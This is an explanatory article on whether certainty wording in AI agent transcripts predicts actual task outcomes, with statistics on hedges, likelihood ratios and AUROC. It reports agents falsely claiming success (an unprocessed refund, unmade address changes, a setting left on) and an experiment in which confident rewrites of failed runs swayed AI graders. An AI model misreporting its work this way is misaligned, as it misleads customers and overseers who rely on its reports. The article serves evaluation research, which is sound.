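# Do certainty markers in AI agent transcripts track actual outcomes?

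## Certainty markers, agent transcripts and outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by looking up records, editing files or running programs. When it stops, it usually writes a short message about what it did. Phrases like "successfully fixed", "this should work" and "I'm not sure" appear throughout the transcript, the written record of the run. These phrases are certainty markers, words that show how committed a writer is to a statement. Both people and the AI systems that grade agents read transcripts to find out whether the work got done.

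*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer "your reservation has been successfully updated, refund of $686 processed to your card" when the airline's database has no record of it. Advani calls a failed run in which the agent says it succeeded a false success. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it failed, for instance by saying "I'm unable to apply that override". People notice a crash or a refusal, but a false success looks like a finished job, so the customer leaves satisfied and never receives the refund.

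A word like "successfully" raises two separate questions. The first is whether runs that end with it succeed more often than runs that end without it. The second is whether the word makes a reader, such as a customer, an engineer or an AI grader, believe that the run succeeded. The answers can differ, because a word can persuade readers even if it doesn't predict success, and readers can also overlook a word that does.

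### What a transcript contains

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task. A typical transcript opens with the user's request. The model then writes reasoning, which is text it produces before it acts and which the user may never see. It then makes a tool call, a command in a fixed format such as "change this booking to that date". The software sends back a tool result, such as a confirmation, an error or a list of search results. This cycle may repeat dozens of times, with messages to the user in between if the task is a conversation. The run ends with the final report, a message in which the agent describes what it did and achieved.

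The model writes the reasoning, messages, tool calls and final report in a transcript, so its certainty markers can appear in any of them. The tool results come from software, and a database returns the same error code however confident the agent was. But a coding agent often writes its own scripts, and if a script ends by printing "Migration successful", the agent's own wording appears in the tool result.

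### How researchers establish the outcome

To test whether the word "successfully" in a transcript tracks actual success, researchers need a measure of the outcome that does not depend on what the agent wrote. Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", for example, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

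Checking the outcome of a customer-service task is fairly mechanical. In τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, the designers specify in advance what the database should contain after a correct run, and a program compares the actual final database with that target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this procedure because it removes subjective judgment from the scoring. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar standard to 507 simulated business tasks in areas such as online retail, car insurance and IT support, where the agent has to update the correct records without side effects elsewhere. For programming tasks, the usual measure is a set of tests. In SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from Python projects, a fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still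 do.

One failed run in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for agents that talk with customers by voice, shows how much detail such a check can recover. The customer needed four database changes: a new shipping address on each of two pending orders, the same address on the customer profile, and an exchange of one item. The agent made only the profile change, then falsely told the customer that it had updated the order addresses too. A person who read only the conversation could easily have scored this run as mostly fine.

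These measures can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the official solution. In another benchmark, the tests required a script at a file path that the task description never mentioned. If an agent confidently reported success in such a run, the report would be counted as false even though the test was at fault. Some work also has no final state to inspect. Experts can disagree about whether a market survey is comprehensive, so the outcome of a research report is a matter of judgment. The strongest evidence about certainty markers therefore comes from tasks whose results can be checked.

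### Hedges and boosters

Linguists were studying this kind of wording half a century before there were agents. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, gave the field its central term, although he meant something broader by it than most later writers. He started from the observation that many ordinary categories have no sharp boundary. People rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins, so "a penguin is a bird" seems true to a degree. To model this, Lakoff used Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. On Lakoff's rough scale, an American man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall to degree 0.8 and very tall to degree 0.5.

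Lakoff described hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". For example, "sort of a bird" fits a chicken but is false of a robin, which simply is a bird. His list also includes "technically", "essentially", "mostly", "very" and "really", so it mixes words that weaken a statement with words that strengthen it.

This older sense still matters for agents. An agent may write "The migration is mostly complete" when nine of ten tables have moved and it has identified the one that hasn't. "Mostly" then describes how much of the work is done, and a reader who takes it as a sign of uncertainty misreads a precise statement about the outcome.

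Near the end of the paper Lakoff turns to a different effect, which he credits to Robin Lakoff. In "I suppose that Harry is coming", the speaker weakens the assertion itself without making Harry or his coming any fuzzier. Later work built mainly on this second idea. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, treats hedges as part of stance, the way writers present themselves and their commitments in a text. Writers use hedges such as "possible", "might" or "perhaps" to withhold full commitment to a claim, and boosters such as "clearly", "obviously" or "demonstrate" to express certainty. Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words in total, and interviewed researchers from those fields. Hedges appeared 14.5 times per 1,000 words and boosters 5.8 times.

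Both overlap with what grammarians call epistemic modality, the expression of how likely or certain a speaker takes something to be. The linguist F. R. Palmer divided it by the kind of judgment involved. "The bug may be in the parser" is speculation, "the bug must be in the parser" is a deduction from evidence, and "the bug will be in the parser" is an assumption based on what is usually true. "This should work", perhaps the most familiar sentence in coding agents' reports, also expresses an expectation, and taken literally it implies that nobody has yet seen the code work.

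None of these words has a fixed numerical value. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked readers for a range instead of a single number. English-speaking readers gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide on average, and readers of different languages disagreed about how much certainty comparable phrases expressed.

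### Certainty and source

"This definitely works" and "the tests passed" can both reassure a reader, but "definitely" conveys how sure the writer is, while "the tests passed" conveys where the belief comes from.

Some languages build the second kind of information into their grammar. Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004), the standard survey of the subject, defines evidentiality as the grammatical marking of the source of information. In Tariana, an Amazonian language that Aikhenvald documented, a speaker who reports that someone played football must choose a verb form that shows whether the speaker saw it, heard it, inferred it from traces, assumed it from general knowledge or learned it from someone else. English speakers don't have to do this, and they use ordinary phrases to give a source, such as "the log shows", "according to the documentation" or "I ran it and". For convenience,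 these phrases can be called evidentials too.

Evidentiality has no settled definition. In 1986, Wallace Chafe used the term for attitudes toward knowledge in general, and Hyland uses it for a writer's commitment to the reliability of a claim. Aikhenvald's narrower sense is more useful for agent transcripts because it separates the source of a claim from certainty about it.

An agent can name a source and still be unsure, as in "the tests passed, but I'm not sure they cover empty passwords". It can also sound certain without having a source, as when an agent that never ran the code writes "this definitely fixes the issue". English sometimes expresses source and certainty in one word, such as "must" when it signals both an inference and a strong belief, but the two are easy to tell apart in many agent reports.

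An evidential points to something in the record that a reader can check. If an agent writes "the tests passed", the transcript should contain a test run with a tool result that shows a pass. "Definitely" gives the reader nothing comparable to check. An agent can also use an evidential falsely. The voice agent that claimed to have updated two order addresses had made no tool call that did so, and a reader can see the mismatch without knowing the correct final database. An evidential can also be true even though the task failed. For example, the tests that passed may be ones the agent wrote itself, while the tests that decide the outcome still fail.

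### Hedges without doubt, boosters without confidence

People often hedge for reasons other than doubt. In Lakoff's example, a sergeant who tells a private "You might want to close that window" is giving an order and uses "might" as a formality. Hyland found the same in academic prose, where hedges also convey modesty and respect for colleagues who may disagree, and protect the writer if someone later overturns the claim.

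Speakers hedge more with people of higher rank and use boosters to persuade. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and used the prompt to vary the social setting, casting the model in roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. The questions stayed the same, but the amount and type of uncertainty wording changed with the setting. Models addressing a monarch almost always expressed some uncertainty, while some models in the neutral setting expressed none. A customer-service agent instructed to be courteous may well hedge for similar reasons, so "it looks like your card was declined" may soften bad news rather than signal doubt.

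Hedges can also reflect genre more than an individual writer's doubt. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, reports 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words in philosophy and 20.0 in marketing, against 8.2 in mechanical engineering. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in how firmly each field can establish its results. But Hyland emphasizes convention, explaining that engineers can leave more unsaid because they share methods and standards of proof with their readers. Petrocelli (2024), in *Between Detachment and Commitment*, follows hedges and boosters from scientific articles into university press releases, which combine spreading knowledge with self-promotion. An agent's final report is somewhat similar, since it both informs the user and presents the agent's own work.

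Boosters such as "clearly" are no more reliable than hedges as evidence of what a writer believes. One sociologist told Hyland about building a "façade of authority" in print and said, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". Language models learned to write from human text, including a good deal by people with that attitude. So before treating "clearly" or "perhaps" as a sign of an agent's confidence, readers need to know how often the agent would use the word regardless of how confident it was.

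### Plain assertion

Many statements in a final report carry neither a hedge nor a booster. Readers usually take a plain assertion such as "The refund has been processed" as certain, because people expect someone who is unsure to say so.

That inference is unreliable for language models. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 60% of all responses were wrong and unhedged. The models of 2026 are far more capable, but the example shows that the absence of a hedge can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

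Plain assertion also causes trouble for anyone who counts markers. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, score the explanations that models write for their moral verdicts with a simple formula:

net stance = 100 × (confidence markers − uncertainty markers) ÷ words

In a marker count, boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely" add to the score, and hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems" subtract from it. The measure is transparent and easy to apply, but a text made entirely of plain assertions scores zero, as does one whose boosters and hedges cancel out, and a reader would be unlikely to find the two equally certain. This matters most in technical writing. In Hyland's figures, electrical engineers used 12.8 hedges and boosters per 1,000 words, while philosophers used 28.2. If coding agents write more like engineers, much of the certainty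 in their reports will be in sentences that contain no markers and so don't affect the score.

The word "successfully" is hard to classify. It works like a booster, in that "successfully updated" adds little to "updated", but it also states the result. Advani sensibly did not try to separate these two functions. The study's search pattern for claims of success matches "successfully" along with unmarked phrases such as "has been processed" and "all set", because in each case the agent presents the task as done.

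### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the mid-twentieth century to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly, such as the distance of an object, from cues that are only partly reliable. The model treats the cues as a lens between the true state of affairs and the person's judgment. For agents, the true state of affairs is the outcome, the cue is the certainty marker, and the judgment is the reader's verdict on whether the task succeeded.

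Each cue has two links. Cue validity is how strongly the marker is related to the actual outcome, and cue use is how strongly it is related to the reader's judgment. In the simplest case, where a single marker is the only thing connecting judgment and outcome, the two multiply:

correlation of judgment with outcome = cue validity × cue use

Suppose the word "successfully" correlates 0.2 with real success and 0.8 with readers' verdicts. The verdicts would then correlate only 0.16 with real success. Readers who relied entirely on the word would reach no more than 0.2. To do better, they would need another cue, such as the tool results, or agents whose wording was more informative.

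A marker that never varies cannot distinguish successful runs from failed ones. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, lets agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in AppWorld's published results recorded "success" 1,503 and 1,099 times and never recorded "fail".

The validity of an agent's certainty markers depends on how well its confidence tracks the outcome and how well its wording reflects that confidence. An agent may be confident and wrong, or it may have good reason for doubt and still write a cheerful report out of courtesy or habit. Both lower the validity of its markers, but the first problem calls for better self-assessment and the second for more candid reporting.

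The two links also need different experiments. Researchers measure validity by collecting many runs with known outcomes and looking at the wording. They can measure use by holding a run fixed and changing only the words. Advani did this on a small scale, having a model rewrite the honest closing messages of failed runs as confident announcements of success while leaving every tool call unchanged. Each of two AI judges changed its verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

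## How to measure whether a marker carries information

Researchers can calculate a marker's cue validity with simple arithmetic once they have a set of runs with known outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in first deciding what counts as a marker and what counts as success.

### Finding the markers

The easiest method is a word list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's net stance score uses one with only twelve hedges and seven boosters. Their program ignores a marker if "not", "never" or another negation appears in the three words before it, so it doesn't count the "clearly" in "not clearly". They removed "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after finding no true hedges in 200 sampled uses, since a sentence like "your reaction is reasonable" makes a judgment. They also left out "should", which usually expresses an obligation in moral advice. A researcher who used their list on coding agents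 would therefore miss the "should" in "this should work", one of the most common hedges there.

Other lists are much broader. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of how models infer the best explanation for evidence, counts "roughly" and "approximately" as uncertainty markers, along with frequency words such as "often" and "sometimes". By that standard, "the tests take roughly 40 seconds" counts as hedged even if its writer has no doubt about it. Two studies using different lists can therefore report different hedging rates for the same text.

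Word lists also ignore context. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, applied a word list to 85 interviews with four public commentators, then had a language model classify every sentence as emphatic, hedged or neutral. In the interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the list flagged 547 sentences as highly certain. The model classified 223 of them (40.8%) differently, including 135 as hedged. One contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", where the list counted both "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Another contained "a certain body", where "certain" means "particular". A negation rule would help with the first phrase, but not with "sort of clear", which the list also scored as certain.

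These errors changed Chen's main result. The word counts showed Dalio using more emphatic language in months when he was more negative, with a correlation of 0.85. The model's classifications gave a correlation of 0.21, which could easily be chance. Two established word lists, including Hyland's, reproduced the high correlation, so the problem was not one badly chosen list. But Chen had no human labels for these sentences, so the 40.8% is how often the two methods disagreed, and some of the mistakes may be the model's.

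Human coders can take context into account, but they need precise definitions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) rated models' answers to factual questions on three levels. "Hedged" covered wording such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". "Qualified" covered "likely" and "generally", and was also the default for a plain assertion. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After rereading the definitions and recoding the answers, they reached 1.0. This shows that they had learned to apply the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one, since most word lists would count "likely" as a hedge.

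A language model can also extract the markers, so nobody has to guess the phrases in advance. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had one do this sentence by sentence. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the extracted markers were genuine and that the model had missed none. But they had told the models under study to use at most one marker per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more. Agent transcripts are messier, so anyone who uses this method on them should repeat the hand check.

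### Checking the outcome separately

The outcome check has to be strict as well as independent of the agent's words. In one task from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent sent the setting as the text "False" instead of the logical value False. The system accepted it without an error, but software commonly treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent confidently reported success and quoted the returned value and the time of the update as evidence. A check that looked only for the word "False" in the database would also have counted the task as a success.

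*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the system that is either true or false. For a task that creates an invoice, the condition is:

success = (the row exists) AND (the invoice number matches) AND (the amount matches)

A program that checks only whether an invoice's row exists will pass an invoice with the wrong amount. Someone has to define success for each task, because a program cannot infer it from the tool call alone. A lax check counts some failures as successes, which makes "Successfully updated" look more trustworthy than it is.

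### The likelihood ratio

Sadi and colleagues' study is a good worked example, although it covers question answering rather than agента runs. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). Each question had a complete form and an incomplete form with the same correct answer. The incomplete form left out what the question was about, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions, and the researchers excluded those replies from the error rates. Of the remaining 1,169 replies, all attempted answers, about 44% were wrong.

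Nobody had asked the models to state their confidence, so any hedge was spontaneous. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40% |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44% |

The likelihood ratio summarizes how strongly a marker points to one outcome over the other. Doctors use it for medical tests, and *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the probability of a test result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. Here a hedge is the test result and a wrong answer is the disease:

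likelihood ratio of a hedge = 24.7% ÷ 11.1% ≈ 2.2

likelihood ratio of no hedge = 75.3% ÷ 88.9% ≈ 0.85

A ratio of 1 means the wording carries no information. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies a convention to plant disease tests in which ratios from 2 to 5 shift the probability by a small but sometimes important amount, and only ratios above 10 shift it by a large amount. For ratios below 1, small shifts start at 0.5. By this convention, a hedge in this study is weak evidence of an error, and the absence of a hedge is almost no evidence of correctness.

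To use the ratio, a reader also needs the base rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong before anyone looks at the wording. The probability after seeing the marker is called the posterior. As *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains, the calculation works on odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

1. The base rate of 44% gives odds of 0.44 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.8.
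2. A hedge multiplies the odds by 2.2, which gives about 1.8.
3. Odds of 1.8 correspond to a probability of 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or 64%.

The same steps with 0.85 give 40% for an answer without a hedge. Both figures match the table, as they must.

The calculation is useful when the base rate changes. Suppose an agent hedged at the same rates as these models but failed on only 10% of its tasks. A hedge would then raise the chance of failure from 10% to about 20%. A reader who assumed that 64% of its hedged answers were wrong would distrust that agent far too much. Agents with different failure rates probably hedge at different rates too, so the ratio needs to be measured again for each one.

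The five models also expressed doubt by asking questions such as "which chief do you mean?", which warn the user more clearly than any "perhaps" could. These replies are not attempted answers, so the table and this calculation leave them out. The result therefore applies only to the wording of attempted answers.

### AUROC

The likelihood ratio describes one marker at a time. To compare whole signals, such as hedging and answer length, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In this example, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

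A yes/no marker produces many ties. If someone drew one wrong and one right answer at random from Sadi and colleagues' data, only the wrong one would contain a hedge in 22% of draws, and only the right one in 8%. In the other 70% the two would look the same. The usual convention counts each tie as half a win, so AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35, or 0.57. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that for a yes/no marker the convention always reduces to a simple average:

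AUROC = (share of wrong answers with the marker + share of right answers without it) ÷ 2

Here the value is (0.247 + 0.889) ÷ 2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level code, so the extra level did not help. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, so there was little for the extra level to separate.

The AUROC of a yes/no marker depends on the rule for ties. Without half credit for ties, it is the product of the two shares instead of their average. In Muschelli's example, AUROC is 0.60 with half credit and 0.36 without it, and two commands in the statistics program Stata returned different values for the same data. An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore result from the rule for ties, which is worth checking before concluding that the marker points the wrong way.

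### Calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a signal separates successes from failures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. In the standard example, from *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a model is well calibrated if 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the event.

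A signal can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another, when the true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly but badly underestimates their risks. An agent that writes "definitely" on runs that succeed 60% of the time and "probably" on runs that succeed 20% of the time has the same problem. Its wording separates better runs from worse ones, but a reader who takes "definitely" literally will overestimate the chance of success.

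A marker can also be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 56% of attempted answers were right. A model that attached "56% confident" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because a reader couldn't use that number to decide which answers to check.

Words have no fixed numerical value, so researchers cannot test their calibration until they assign one. Suppose readers take an unhedged answer to be 95% likely to be right and a hedged one 60%. The true figures in this study were 60% and 36%, so the readers would be far too trusting in both cases. Learning the true figures would fix their calibration, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, would stay at 0.57 because it depends only on how the answers are ranked, and unhedged answers would still rank above hedged ones. Better discrimination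 would require the agent to choose its words differently.

*Calibration*, an article about medical prediction, cites systematic reviews which found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

### Difficulty and length

A marker can appear to track outcomes when it only tracks task difficulty. An agent might complete 90 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones, and hedge in 10% of its reports on easy tasks and 40% of its reports on hard ones, regardless of how the run went. Within each group, the hedges carry no information about the outcome. But in the pooled data, hedges appear in 36% of failures and 17.5% of successes. The likelihood ratio is 2.1, almost the same as in Sadi and colleagues' study.

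A hedge that only reflects how hard the task was is informative to a customer who doesn't know the difficulty, but not to an engineer who does. To measure what a marker adds for the engineer, researchers have to compare successes and failures on the same task or adjust for difficulty statistically.

Sadi and colleagues did the latter, using the odds ratio, which here is the odds of a hedge in a wrong answer divided by the odds of a hedge in a right one. The counts in the table give a ratio of 2.6. Adjusting statistically for differences among questions and among the five models gave 2.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.9. Question difficulty therefore explains little of the association, and the hedges carried some information about individual answers.

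In the paired questions, confident wording was less reliable when the models had to guess what the user meant. Removing the subject of a question raised the error rate from 39% to 52%. Hedges appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference that could be chance. Right answers contained hedges twice as often when the question was incomplete. A hedged answer was wrong about 64% of the time with either form, while an unhedged answer was wrong 35% of the time when the question was complete and 49% when it was not.

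Length causes a similar problem. If 2% of an agent's sentences contain a hedge, a five-sentence report has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a fifty-sentence report has about a 64% chance. If failed runs lead to longer reports, hedges will appear to predict failure even if the agent places them at random. Counting markers per 100 words removes much of this effect, and researchers can also test whether length alone predicts the outcome as well as the markers do.

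The measure of success can also depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty and seven automatic ways of deciding whether its answer was correct. One common correctness measure, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, favors short answers, and several of the uncertainty estimates also vary with length. An answer's length alone seemed to be a competitive predictor of correctness under word-overlap measures, but it ranked last under LLM judges, which agreed best with human raters on a sample of 450 answers.

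### Labels that share the signal's words

Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that random mistakes in the success labels move AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any signal. If the mistakes are related to the signal, AUROC can be too high or too low, and more data will not correct it.

Certainty markers can falsely appear to track outcomes if the outcome label depends on the report's wording. If an LLM judge marks a final report down because it contains "I'm not sure", hedges will predict failure only because the judge used them to decide what failed. Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges for question answering in general, but warn that vocabulary and writing style could link the label to the uncertainty signal when that signal is itself verbal. Labeling outcomes by checking the database avoids this problem. Advani took claims of success in one benchmark from the agents' closing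 messages, and repeated the analysis on AppWorld partly to rule out a labeling artifact.

Human raters can make the same mistake. When Sadi and colleagues reviewed their labels, they found both raters had scored many requests for clarification as wrong answers. One such reply began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" and should have counted as declining to answer under the study's rules. With help from an AI system, the researchers reviewed 468 replies with similar language and relabeled 247 as non-answers. Of those 247, 238 were replies to incomplete questions.

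The correction has a large effect on the hedging result, because these replies combined doubtful wording with a label of "wrong". If all 247 had stayed in the data as hedged errors, 49% of wrong answers would have contained a hedge instead of 25%, and the likelihood ratio would have doubled to 4.4. These figures are upper limits, since the raters had marked a few of the replies correct and some may have contained no hedge. The raters' agreement on correctness (kappa 0.85) did not reveal the mislabeling, because both had made the same mistake on all 19 of these replies in the sample they both scored.

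### Rare markers and missed ones

Some phrases are informative but rarely appear. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* (Chatterjee, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) uses invented patients to show how this affects the statistics, and the same numbers can be applied to agent runs. Suppose a common marker appears in 200 of 400 runs. Of the runs with the marker, 140 fail, compared with 60 of the 200 without it. A rare marker appears in only 10 of 210 runs. Of those 10 runs, 7 fail, compared with 60 of the 200 without it. The odds ratio is 5.44 for both markers, but AUROC is 0.70 for the common marker and 0.54 for the rare one.

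A reader who sees the rare marker should raise the estimated chance of failure from 32% to 70%. Its AUROC is only 0.54 because 60 of the 67 failures don't contain it, which makes it nearly useless for sorting all 210 runs. In an agent's reports, a phrase like "I could not confirm that the change was saved" might behave this way. Researchers need to report both the odds ratio, which shows how strongly such a marker is associated with failure, and AUROC, which reflects how seldom it helps.

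Rare markers also provide little data. If a marker appears in 10 runs and 7 of them fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Liu and Cohan, who study how markers relate to a model's own confidence, analyze only markers that appear at least ten times, and they found that their main results held when they raised the minimum to 100. When hundreds of phrases are tested, a few will look informative by luck, so a phrase that stands out in one batch of runs needs a second batch to confirm it.

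Finally, an agent may express doubt in words that are not on the list. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedge words were precise signs of uncertainty, but how well they could be detected depended heavily on the subject area. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their list only partly captures longer constructions such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". A coding agent might write "I wasn't able to run the full test suite", which clearly warns the reader but contains no standard hedge.

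The error from an incomplete list depends on which markers it misses. If a list had found only half the hedges in Sadi and colleagues' data, missing them at the same rate in right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio would still be 2.2, but AUROC would fall from 0.57 to 0.53. If agents use the unlisted phrases mainly in failed runs, the likelihood ratio will also be too low. Researchers can check for this by reading a sample of failed runs in which the list found no markers.

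## Confident speech in research on lying and witness testimony

Psychologists have studied for decades whether a speaker's manner shows if a statement is true. Deception researchers compare liars with people telling the truth, while eyewitness researchers compare witnesses who remember correctly with those who are honestly mistaken. How certain a speaker sounds is a poor guide to whether they are lying, but a witness's stated confidence can be a very good guide to accuracy if police record it at the first identification and run the procedure properly.

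### Do liars sound less certain?

In a typical deception experiment, researchers ask some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, for instance about their opinions or an event they saw. They then look for cues, or behaviors that differ between the two groups. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) is a meta-analysis that pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from earlier studies. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling. But many behaviors had only a weak link to lying or no discernible link.

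The size of each difference is given by Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Four of the cues concern certainty:

| Cue | d | More common among | AUROC | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding uncertain | 0.30 | Liars | 0.58 | 56% |
| Tentative wording | 0.16 | Truth-tellers | 0.55 | 53% |
| Spontaneous corrections | 0.29 | Truth-tellers | 0.58 | 56% |
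| Admitted lack of memory | 0.42 | Truth-tellers | 0.62 | 58% |

The last two columns are calculated from d, assuming that both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and that half the statements are lies. The bell shape is only an approximation for cues such as corrections, which many speakers never make. The estimate for tentative wording is based on only three studies, and the true effect could easily be zero.

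Liars scored higher on "sounding uncertain," a general impression of how insecure or unassertive a speaker seems, based on voice as well as words. But truth-tellers were more likely to correct themselves ("no, it was Tuesday") and to admit gaps in memory ("I don't remember what the driver was wearing"). DePaulo and colleagues describe liars' stories as having fewer ordinary imperfections. A liar who wants to be believed may leave out corrections and admitted gaps because they seem to weaken the story. A researcher who counted both a hesitant voice and an admitted memory gap as "uncertainty" would therefore be combining a cue more common in liars with one more common in truth-tellers.

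An effect of this size is a real average difference between the groups, but it is too small to act on in a single case. Suppose an interviewer draws a line halfway between the average liar and the average truth-teller, and accuses everyone who sounds more uncertain than that. With a d of 0.30, the interviewer would catch 56% of the liars and falsely accuse 44% of the truth-tellers. The likelihood ratio is 56 ÷ 44, or about 1.3. If one statement in ten is a lie, hearing an uncertain speaker raises the chance of a lie from 10% to about 12%.

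Studies that count words are no more consistent. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies that used software to look for linguistic cues to deception. Liars expressed more negative emotion and used fewer words about what they had seen, heard or felt, but they expressed no more uncertainty than truth-tellers.

Researchers found a different pattern in televised appeals by 78 people for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that relative. The killers used fewer words overall than the honest pleaders but more tentative ones. The researchers suggested that lying took mental effort and that the killers were distancing themselves from what they said.

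The evidence is mixed on whether the difference comes from the stakes, which are far higher for a murderer on television than for a student in a laboratory. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, but a 2014 meta-analysis by the psychologists Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found that motivation made no difference to how well cues separated lies from truths. The setting may matter in other ways, since even an honest relative in a missing-person case is in a very unusual position. The sample of 78 pleas is also too small to establish how liars talk in general.

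### What makes people suspicious

People are barely better than chance at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which people judged whether others were lying. Their judgments were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. People who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

One possible reason lie-catchers fail is that they look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that a liar's gaze reveals the lie, although eye contact has essentially no relation to lying. The other possibility is that there are no strong signs to find. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used the lens model to decide between these explanations, because it measures how well a cue indicates lying separately from how much people rely on it.

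They did not rely on what people say they look for. They collected 153 sets of speakers whose behavior researchers had recorded and whose honesty other people had judged, and calculated which behaviors went with being judged a liar. They then compared the results with the data on actual lying from DePaulo and colleagues. A minus sign means that people who showed more of the quality seemed less deceptive, or were less often lying:

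| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive (cue use) | Correlation with lying (cue validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Giving a plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Giving details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Making eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Sounding uncertain correlated at 0.43 with being judged dishonest but only 0.14 with actually being dishonest. If this cue were the only link between listeners' judgments and the truth, the two would correlate at 0.06 (0.43 × 0.14). The gap is wider for competence. People who seemed competent came across as honest, but seeming competent had almost no relation to actual honesty. The estimate of that relation comes from only three studies with 90 speakers in total.

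These correlations do not prove that uncertainty itself caused the suspicion. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, notes that cues occur together and that listeners respond to a speaker's overall demeanor. Someone who sounds uncertain may also seem nervous or give an implausible account, and those qualities may account for part of the 0.43 correlation.

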